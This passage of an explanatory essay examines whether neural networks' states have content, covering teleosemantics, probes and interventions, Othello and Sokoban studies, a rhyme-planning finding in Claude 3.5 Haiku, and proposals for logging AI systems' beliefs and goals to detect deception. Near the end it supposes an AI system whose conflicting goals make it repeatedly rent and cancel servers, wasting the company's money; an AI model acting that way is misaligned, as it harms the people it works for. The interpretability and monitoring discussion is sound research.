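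Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but argues that another part of teleosemantics does. The theory assigns content to a state only if other parts of the system, called consumers, use it to guide behaviour, and Wu argues that this use presupposes a system already organised around representations. Teleosemantics could then explain what such a system's states are about, but not how the system came to be organised that way. Wu raises similar objections to other theories, including predictive processing, and concludes that philosophers lack the concepts to explain how a system becomes organised around representations. If so, it would also be difficult to say whether a language model has become organised that way.

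A teleosemanticist can reply that a state need not be used as a representation at the start. Before Garson and Papineau's rat learned anything, its red-sensitive neuron already affected the neuron that triggers feeding, but this was only cause and effect. The connection acquired a function when the brain kept it because of what it did. Gradient descent is an even clearer example. In an untrained network, later units already respond to earlier ones, but in arbitrary ways set by random weights. Each update then changes the weights by a calculation like the one from 0.5 to 0.48, which we can describe without mentioning content. Eventually the later units respond in ways that reduce the error because the earlier states correspond to something. There may be no exact step at which content appears, but that is also true of the animal that gradually adapts to a prism.

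Wu's requirement about error is harder to satisfy. A separate program calculates the error during training and does not normally run when people use the finished model, so the standard that training sets might seem to lie outside the network. A toad that snaps at a pellet may also be unable to register its mistake. If Wu's requirement excludes toads, a teleosemanticist can say that it describes a more demanding kind of representation, which basic functions do not explain on their own. The weakness of this reply is that people who ask whether a language model represents the world may have the more demanding kind in mind.

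### Copied weights and lucky networks

Developers often train a model once and run many copies. The copies are not trained themselves, but each of their weights has its value because the original had that value, and the original had it because of its effect on the error. On a historical view, the copies' states therefore have the same functions and contents as the original's. If a copying fault changes a weight from 0.48 to −0.48, the weight is defective in the same sense as a damaged heart.

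Copying also introduces competition, which gradient descent lacks. Companies keep and copy models that do well and abandon others, so whole models have competitors and descendants. This process favours whatever makes a company keep a model, which may be its popularity rather than its accuracy. It might therefore give some states functions that conflict with those they acquired in training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a "Swamp LLM", the counterpart of Swampman. A computer assigns random weights to an untrained model, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states are not about anything, and that there is no objective basis for counting some of its answers as correct and others as mistakes. A short period of training would begin to change this.

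In another of their cases, "Lucky Pre-Training", a model learns only to predict text but by chance ends up with the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. If pre-training can give some states content, the lucky model has that content, but it lacks whatever content the other model got from preference tuning.

An engineer could not discover these differences by examining the weights, and would not need to know about them to predict what either model will do next. Historical theories usually have this drawback, and it may be easier to accept here than in Swampman's case, since fewer people are certain that a language model has thoughts. People could still call the lucky model's answers false, because the answers are English sentences that English speakers can compare with the facts. On the historical view, however, only the sentences, as people interpret them, would be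 false, and no state inside the model would be in error.

A network can also be correct by chance in a less far-fetched way. Suppose an engineer creates 1,024 networks with random weights and tests each on the same ten yes-or-no questions. If each network is in effect guessing, about one will answer all ten correctly. The engineer keeps that network because its answers were right and deletes the rest, so it seems to have a history of selection over rivals, which gradient descent lacks. But nothing inside it carries information about the answers, and it will probably get about five of the next ten questions right. Shea, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, would deny that its states have content about the answers, because they require a state to carry information as well as have a suitable history. Gradient descent can meet both requirements without rivals, since it adjusts a state over many examples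 and can preserve that state because of what it corresponds to.

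## Reading activations in artificial networks as descriptions or as plans

Even if training gives a network's states content, researchers still have to find out which state has which content. They can read every activation exactly, but the activations are only numbers, and a complete account of how the network computes with them could leave out anything they represent, such as boards, boxes or rhymes. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside these networks, therefore rely heavily on probes, which roughly correspond to recording from neurons, and interventions, which roughly correspond to stimulating or silencing them.

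### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and bases its answer on the total. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

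Decoding a property from a network's activations is a weak result, as it is with firing rates. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), under a mild assumption, a language model's activations for a sentence contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could therefore find in the activations anything it could have found in the text. Many researchers prefer linear probes, but the rest of the network may not use even the information that a linear probe can read.

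In this invented case, a network judges whether film reviews are favourable. At one layer, each review produces two numbers, x and y, and the rest of the network computes:

score = 2x + 0y

The network classifies a review as favourable if its score is above zero. The number y depends on the length of the review. It is usually positive for long reviews and negative for short ones, so a probe that reads y can distinguish them with 95 per cent accuracy. If a researcher removes this direction by setting y to 0 for every review, the network's outputs stay the same, although the probe then does no better than chance. For example, a long review with x = 1.5 and y = 0.9 has a score of 3 both before and after the change. On a consumer-based theory, y has no content about length in this network, because nothing in the network responds to y.

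A lack of effect can also be misleading. Suppose a third number, z, follows length as closely as y does, and later units treat a review as long whenever y + z is above zero. With y set to 0, the sum still follows length through z, so almost every output stays the same even though the network uses length. The researcher would have to set both numbers to 0 to discover this. Experiments on area LIP had the same problem, because other parts of a monkey's brain could compensate for the silenced neurons.

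### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, develops these tools into a test for representation. She divides a network at the layer of interest into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which computes the output from them. This is much like Millikan's distinction between producers and consumers. On Harding's proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

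1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks that different theories of content could adapt, not as a strict definition.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test the second, a researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing a sentence that begins "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on a state that represents the subject as singular, removing this information should bring both probabilities to about 50 per cent. If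 the model instead gave 99 per cent to "was" after the removal, its output might be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had used information about number.

The same activations usually carry information about several properties, so an intervention on number may also disrupt information about sentence structure. Researchers can check only some of these other properties, and they don't know exactly how the downstream part reads the information. Harding therefore recommends training several probes and checking that the intervention works against all of them. In the film review example, a probe that relied on z would still succeed after the researcher set y to 0, which would show that the intervention was incomplete.

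For the third criterion, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, and changes the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, this supports the researcher's explanation.

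Whether an output has improved depends on the task, which Harding stipulates. This lets her set aside the question of which part of a model's training sets the standard of success, but the answer can change the result of her test. In the earlier example of texts that wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, the model's "Sydney" state is a misrepresentation by her test if the task is to give true answers, but not if the task is to predict the texts.

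*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that making representation relative to a task in this way makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. The objection has some force, since a state might do the same job when a model translates a text and when it summarises one. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. A false state does not guarantee failure, as the thirsty monkey in Papineau's example found water despite its false belief. But without the misrepresentation criterion, it is hard to say how a representation differs from any other cause that carries information and affects the output.

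### The board position in Othello networks

The best-known descriptive case comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which studied a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated legal games, and never on a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain this result, because a network trained without any games that opened with one of the four possible first moves made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

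Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, which was not much better than for an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. The network's predictions then often seemed to match the legal moves on the altered board.

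*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler way to read and change the board position. Its probes use the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so a network that used these categories would have no single direction for "black". This would explain why the original linear probes did so badly. The researchers only had to add one vector to the activations at each layer to change the state of a square.

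The new categories also make better sense as content. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so a mapping rule based on "mine" and "yours" explains the successful predictions more directly than one based on black and white. The nonlinear probes had found real information, but decoded it into categories that the rest of the network apparently did not use.

The invented film-review network has a real counterpart. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), interventions on the position worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. The probe was still close to its best accuracy in the last few layers, where intervening seems to have made little difference. By then, the network may have already used the position to choose its prediction. The information in the last layers would then be left over from earlier processing, and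 a consumer-based theory would give it no content.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that earlier studies do not explain why a representation of the board emerges. The training objective partly explains this, because the position determines which moves are legal, but it does not explain how the network comes to compute the position.

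The state is clearly descriptive by Shea's definition, whatever the full explanation. Moves already made determine the position, so the state cannot bring it about. The predictions succeed because the state describes the position correctly.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A bad push can make the level impossible to solve, so it helps to plan ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the results of its moves. It processed the board three times before each move.

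Bush and colleagues defined two properties for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property is one of four directions or "never". They trained linear probes to predict these properties from the 32 numbers the network holds for each square at each layer. A probe with 32 inputs and five possible answers has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. It did far better than a similar probe that used the board directly as input.

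When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of processing. As it processed, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In some levels, the network seemed to start with a short route and replace it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. Bush and colleagues count this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is part of their definition of planning. However, these are selected examples, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements.

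The probes cannot show whether the states are forecasts or instructions, because the researchers labelled each square by what the agent later did, and both a forecast and an instruction would correlate with that.

The researchers therefore built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random vectors of similar size. The table gives average success rates over 200 levels of each type.

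| Route changed | Layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are less clear than these averages suggest. At layer 3, the five sets of random vectors succeeded in 27.8 per cent of levels on average, but the standard deviation was 37.9, so at least one set must have succeeded in over two thirds of the levels. Perhaps many large disturbances on the short route are enough to keep the agent off it. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because the random vectors almost never worked there.

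The agent's training supports reading these states as directive. The agent earned rewards for getting boxes onto targets, so a state that led it to push a box to the right was useful because the box then went right. On Shea's definition, the state's content is something like "push this box right". The state could also be descriptive if the network uses it to plan what the agent will do after the box moves, just as a motor command for the arm can also indicate where the arm will be.

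The states for boxes also do better than the states for steps on Ward's test, which is whether a state can lead to the same outcome through different behaviours. To push a box right, the agent must first get to its left side, and the moves needed depend on the walls and on where the agent starts. By contrast, stepping onto a square from the left always takes the same final move. An experimenter could hold the state for one box fixed, vary the agent's starting position, and check whether the agent still made the same push.

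Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies on which the probes were more accurate also tended to benefit more from extra time to process the board. This correlation is evidence about the network's history, but it does not prove that training preserved these states because they helped the agent solve levels.

### A rhyme word that appears early

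In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a possible plan in one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of this line, patterns of activation associated with "rabbit" and with another possible rhyme, "habit", were active. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

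These interventions show that the early state affects the whole line, not just its last word. Anthropic's researchers called this planning. But a model that only predicts text might also need such a state, because the best prediction of a line's middle words may depend on how the line will end.

During pre-training, the model learns to predict poems that others have already written. If a poet's line ended in "rabbit", an early state for "rabbit" helped the model predict earlier words such as "starving". The state helped because the line did end that way, and it had no influence on what the poet wrote. It therefore meets Shea's definition of descriptive content, with content such as "this line will end in 'rabbit'".

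When people use the model, the state does help make the line end in "rabbit", because a program adds each word the model produces to the text before the model predicts the next one. But if the state's only history is pre-training, causing this ending is not its function, because doing so never helped explain why the state persisted. The state is still a forecast of the ending, even though it now makes that ending more likely.

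Training by reward gives the early state a different kind of content. If the model writes a whole couplet and people or a program reward it for a good rhyme, the state is useful because it makes the line end in "rabbit", so its content is something like "end this line with 'rabbit'". Developers normally use both pre-training and reward for models like Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the same state may be descriptive because of pre-training and directive because of reward. To find out, researchers could check whether the state existed after pre-training, but they would also need to know whether the later training would have changed it if it had not led to good rhymes.

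Ward's test can distinguish a flexible state from a mere trigger, but not a plan from a forecast of somebody else's plan. Suppose a researcher supplies several openings for the second line, such as "His hunger was like" and "He ran through the garden". If the "rabbit" state leads the model to a suitable ending each time, it produces one outcome by different routes. But a model that accurately predicted a skilled poet would do the same, because the poet would also adjust the middle of the line to reach the rhyme. This difficulty does not arise for the Sokoban agent, which learned from the results of its own moves.

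### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

The difference between forecasts and plans matters for a proposal by Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants researchers to develop "thought logging", which would record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. Researchers would need to identify whole propositions as well as active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" occur both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to. They would also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

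Chalmers recognises that words such as "belief" and "desire" may assume too much about AI systems. He therefore allows for "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

For the couplet, a thought log would have to record whether the model expects the line to end in "rabbit" or aims to end it that way. On a historical theory, neither the weights nor the activations contain the answer. Chalmers compares his project to one the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974, which was to work out everything a person called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. On teleosemantic theories, those facts must include Karl's past, and someone compiling a thought log would likewise need records of the system's training. Without those records, they could not distinguish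 a trained model from the "Swamp LLM".

People who want to predict what a system will do next may not need to know its history. If they block one route to a harmful outcome and the system finds another, that matters whether the underlying state is a plan or a forecast. Ward's causal test is therefore more useful for prediction than a version based on functions. History matters more when people want to correct the system, because they need to know whether its training rewarded the harmful behaviour or something has gone wrong since.

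A log would also have to cover the right vehicles. Chalmers and Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, both distinguish what a network stores in its weights from what its activations represent at a given moment. Mallory argues that researchers should not expect to find only one kind of vehicle. He thinks that in a language model, some content belongs to directions in activation space and some to the distances between activations.

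Suppose three words produce the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). An attention head, a component that determines how much the processing of each word draws on other words, compares two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 0.8 for the first two words and 0 for the first and third. Real attention heads first transform the vectors using learned weights. If later processing depends on these results, the relation between two vectors may have content that a probe reading one vector at a time would miss. Mallory holds that such a relation represents something only if the network has an operation that uses it. Shea similarly claims that the connections between a rat's place cells have content only if the rat uses them.

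Mallory also accepts the philosopher Corey Maley's point that two vehicles can have the same content. In the film-review example, both y and z could represent that a review is long. A log that listed a separate belief for each vehicle would then list the belief that the review is long twice.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also use "feature" in two senses. It can mean a vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, or a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the couplet example, the "rabbit feature" could therefore be a pattern of activation, the animal or the word. Finding the pattern does not show whether it represents the animal, the word or the end of the line.

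Even the number of patterns may be unclear. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders to break activations down into components, only a few of which are active at once. The components can be coarser or finer depending on the settings the researchers choose, so one feature may split into several when the settings change. Many researchers take this to mean that they have not yet found the correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct one, and suggest judging decompositions by how well they serve particular aims, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

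Their pluralism is reasonable for those aims, but it makes thought logging harder. One decomposition might attribute to the model a single goal, to rhyme with "grab it", while another attributes two competing goals, to write "rabbit" and to write "habit". A teleosemanticist can rule out some decompositions, because a vehicle must be something later processing responds to. But as with memory traces in the brain, later processing may respond to activity at several scales, in which case more than one log could be correct.

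### Goals that work against one another

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts two ways of deciding what a system's goals are. Instrumentalists attribute goals to a system when its behaviour fits a certain pattern. The pattern has to make sense as a whole, so the goals they attribute are bound to be fairly coherent. Realists such as Shea look for internal states that really have directive content. They can identify these states one at a time, so a network could contain many that work against one another. Even a complete and accurate list of such a network's goals might not describe an agent.

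Suppose a company's AI system has one state that directs it to reduce waiting times and another that directs it to save money. When the first state controls its behaviour, the system rents an extra server for a 50-dollar set-up charge. An hour later the second takes over, and the system cancels the server for a 20-dollar fee. After ten rounds, the company has spent 700 dollars on these charges alone, and customers wait as long as they did at the start. Each state might be directive by Shea's definition and produce its outcome in various ways, but the system as a whole keeps reversing its own actions.

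Shea argues that realist accounts of agency should therefore include mechanisms for coherence, such as a fairly stable way of weighing goals against each other. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people's goals often conflict too. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep their friends' respect, and usually manages to take both into account. Shea thinks a system needs these mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing each goal, because it also gets better at undermining its other goals.

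The Sokoban agent has some coherence of this kind. In one example from Bush and colleagues, it changes which target it plans to push a box to. Since each target holds one box, a good plan for one box depends on the plans for the other three. But all four plans serve the same reward, so the agent, unlike the company's system, never has to weigh different goals against each other.

For many newer systems, it is also unclear where to look for coherence. Developers combine language models with stored memories, tools and programs that run the same model several times. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the language model, to one of the modules around it or to the whole system. A program that compares the cost of waiting with the cost of renting servers could make the company's system coherent without changing the model inside it. Researchers who logged only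 the model's activations would still find two conflicting goals, and might wrongly conclude that the system would keep renting and cancelling servers.
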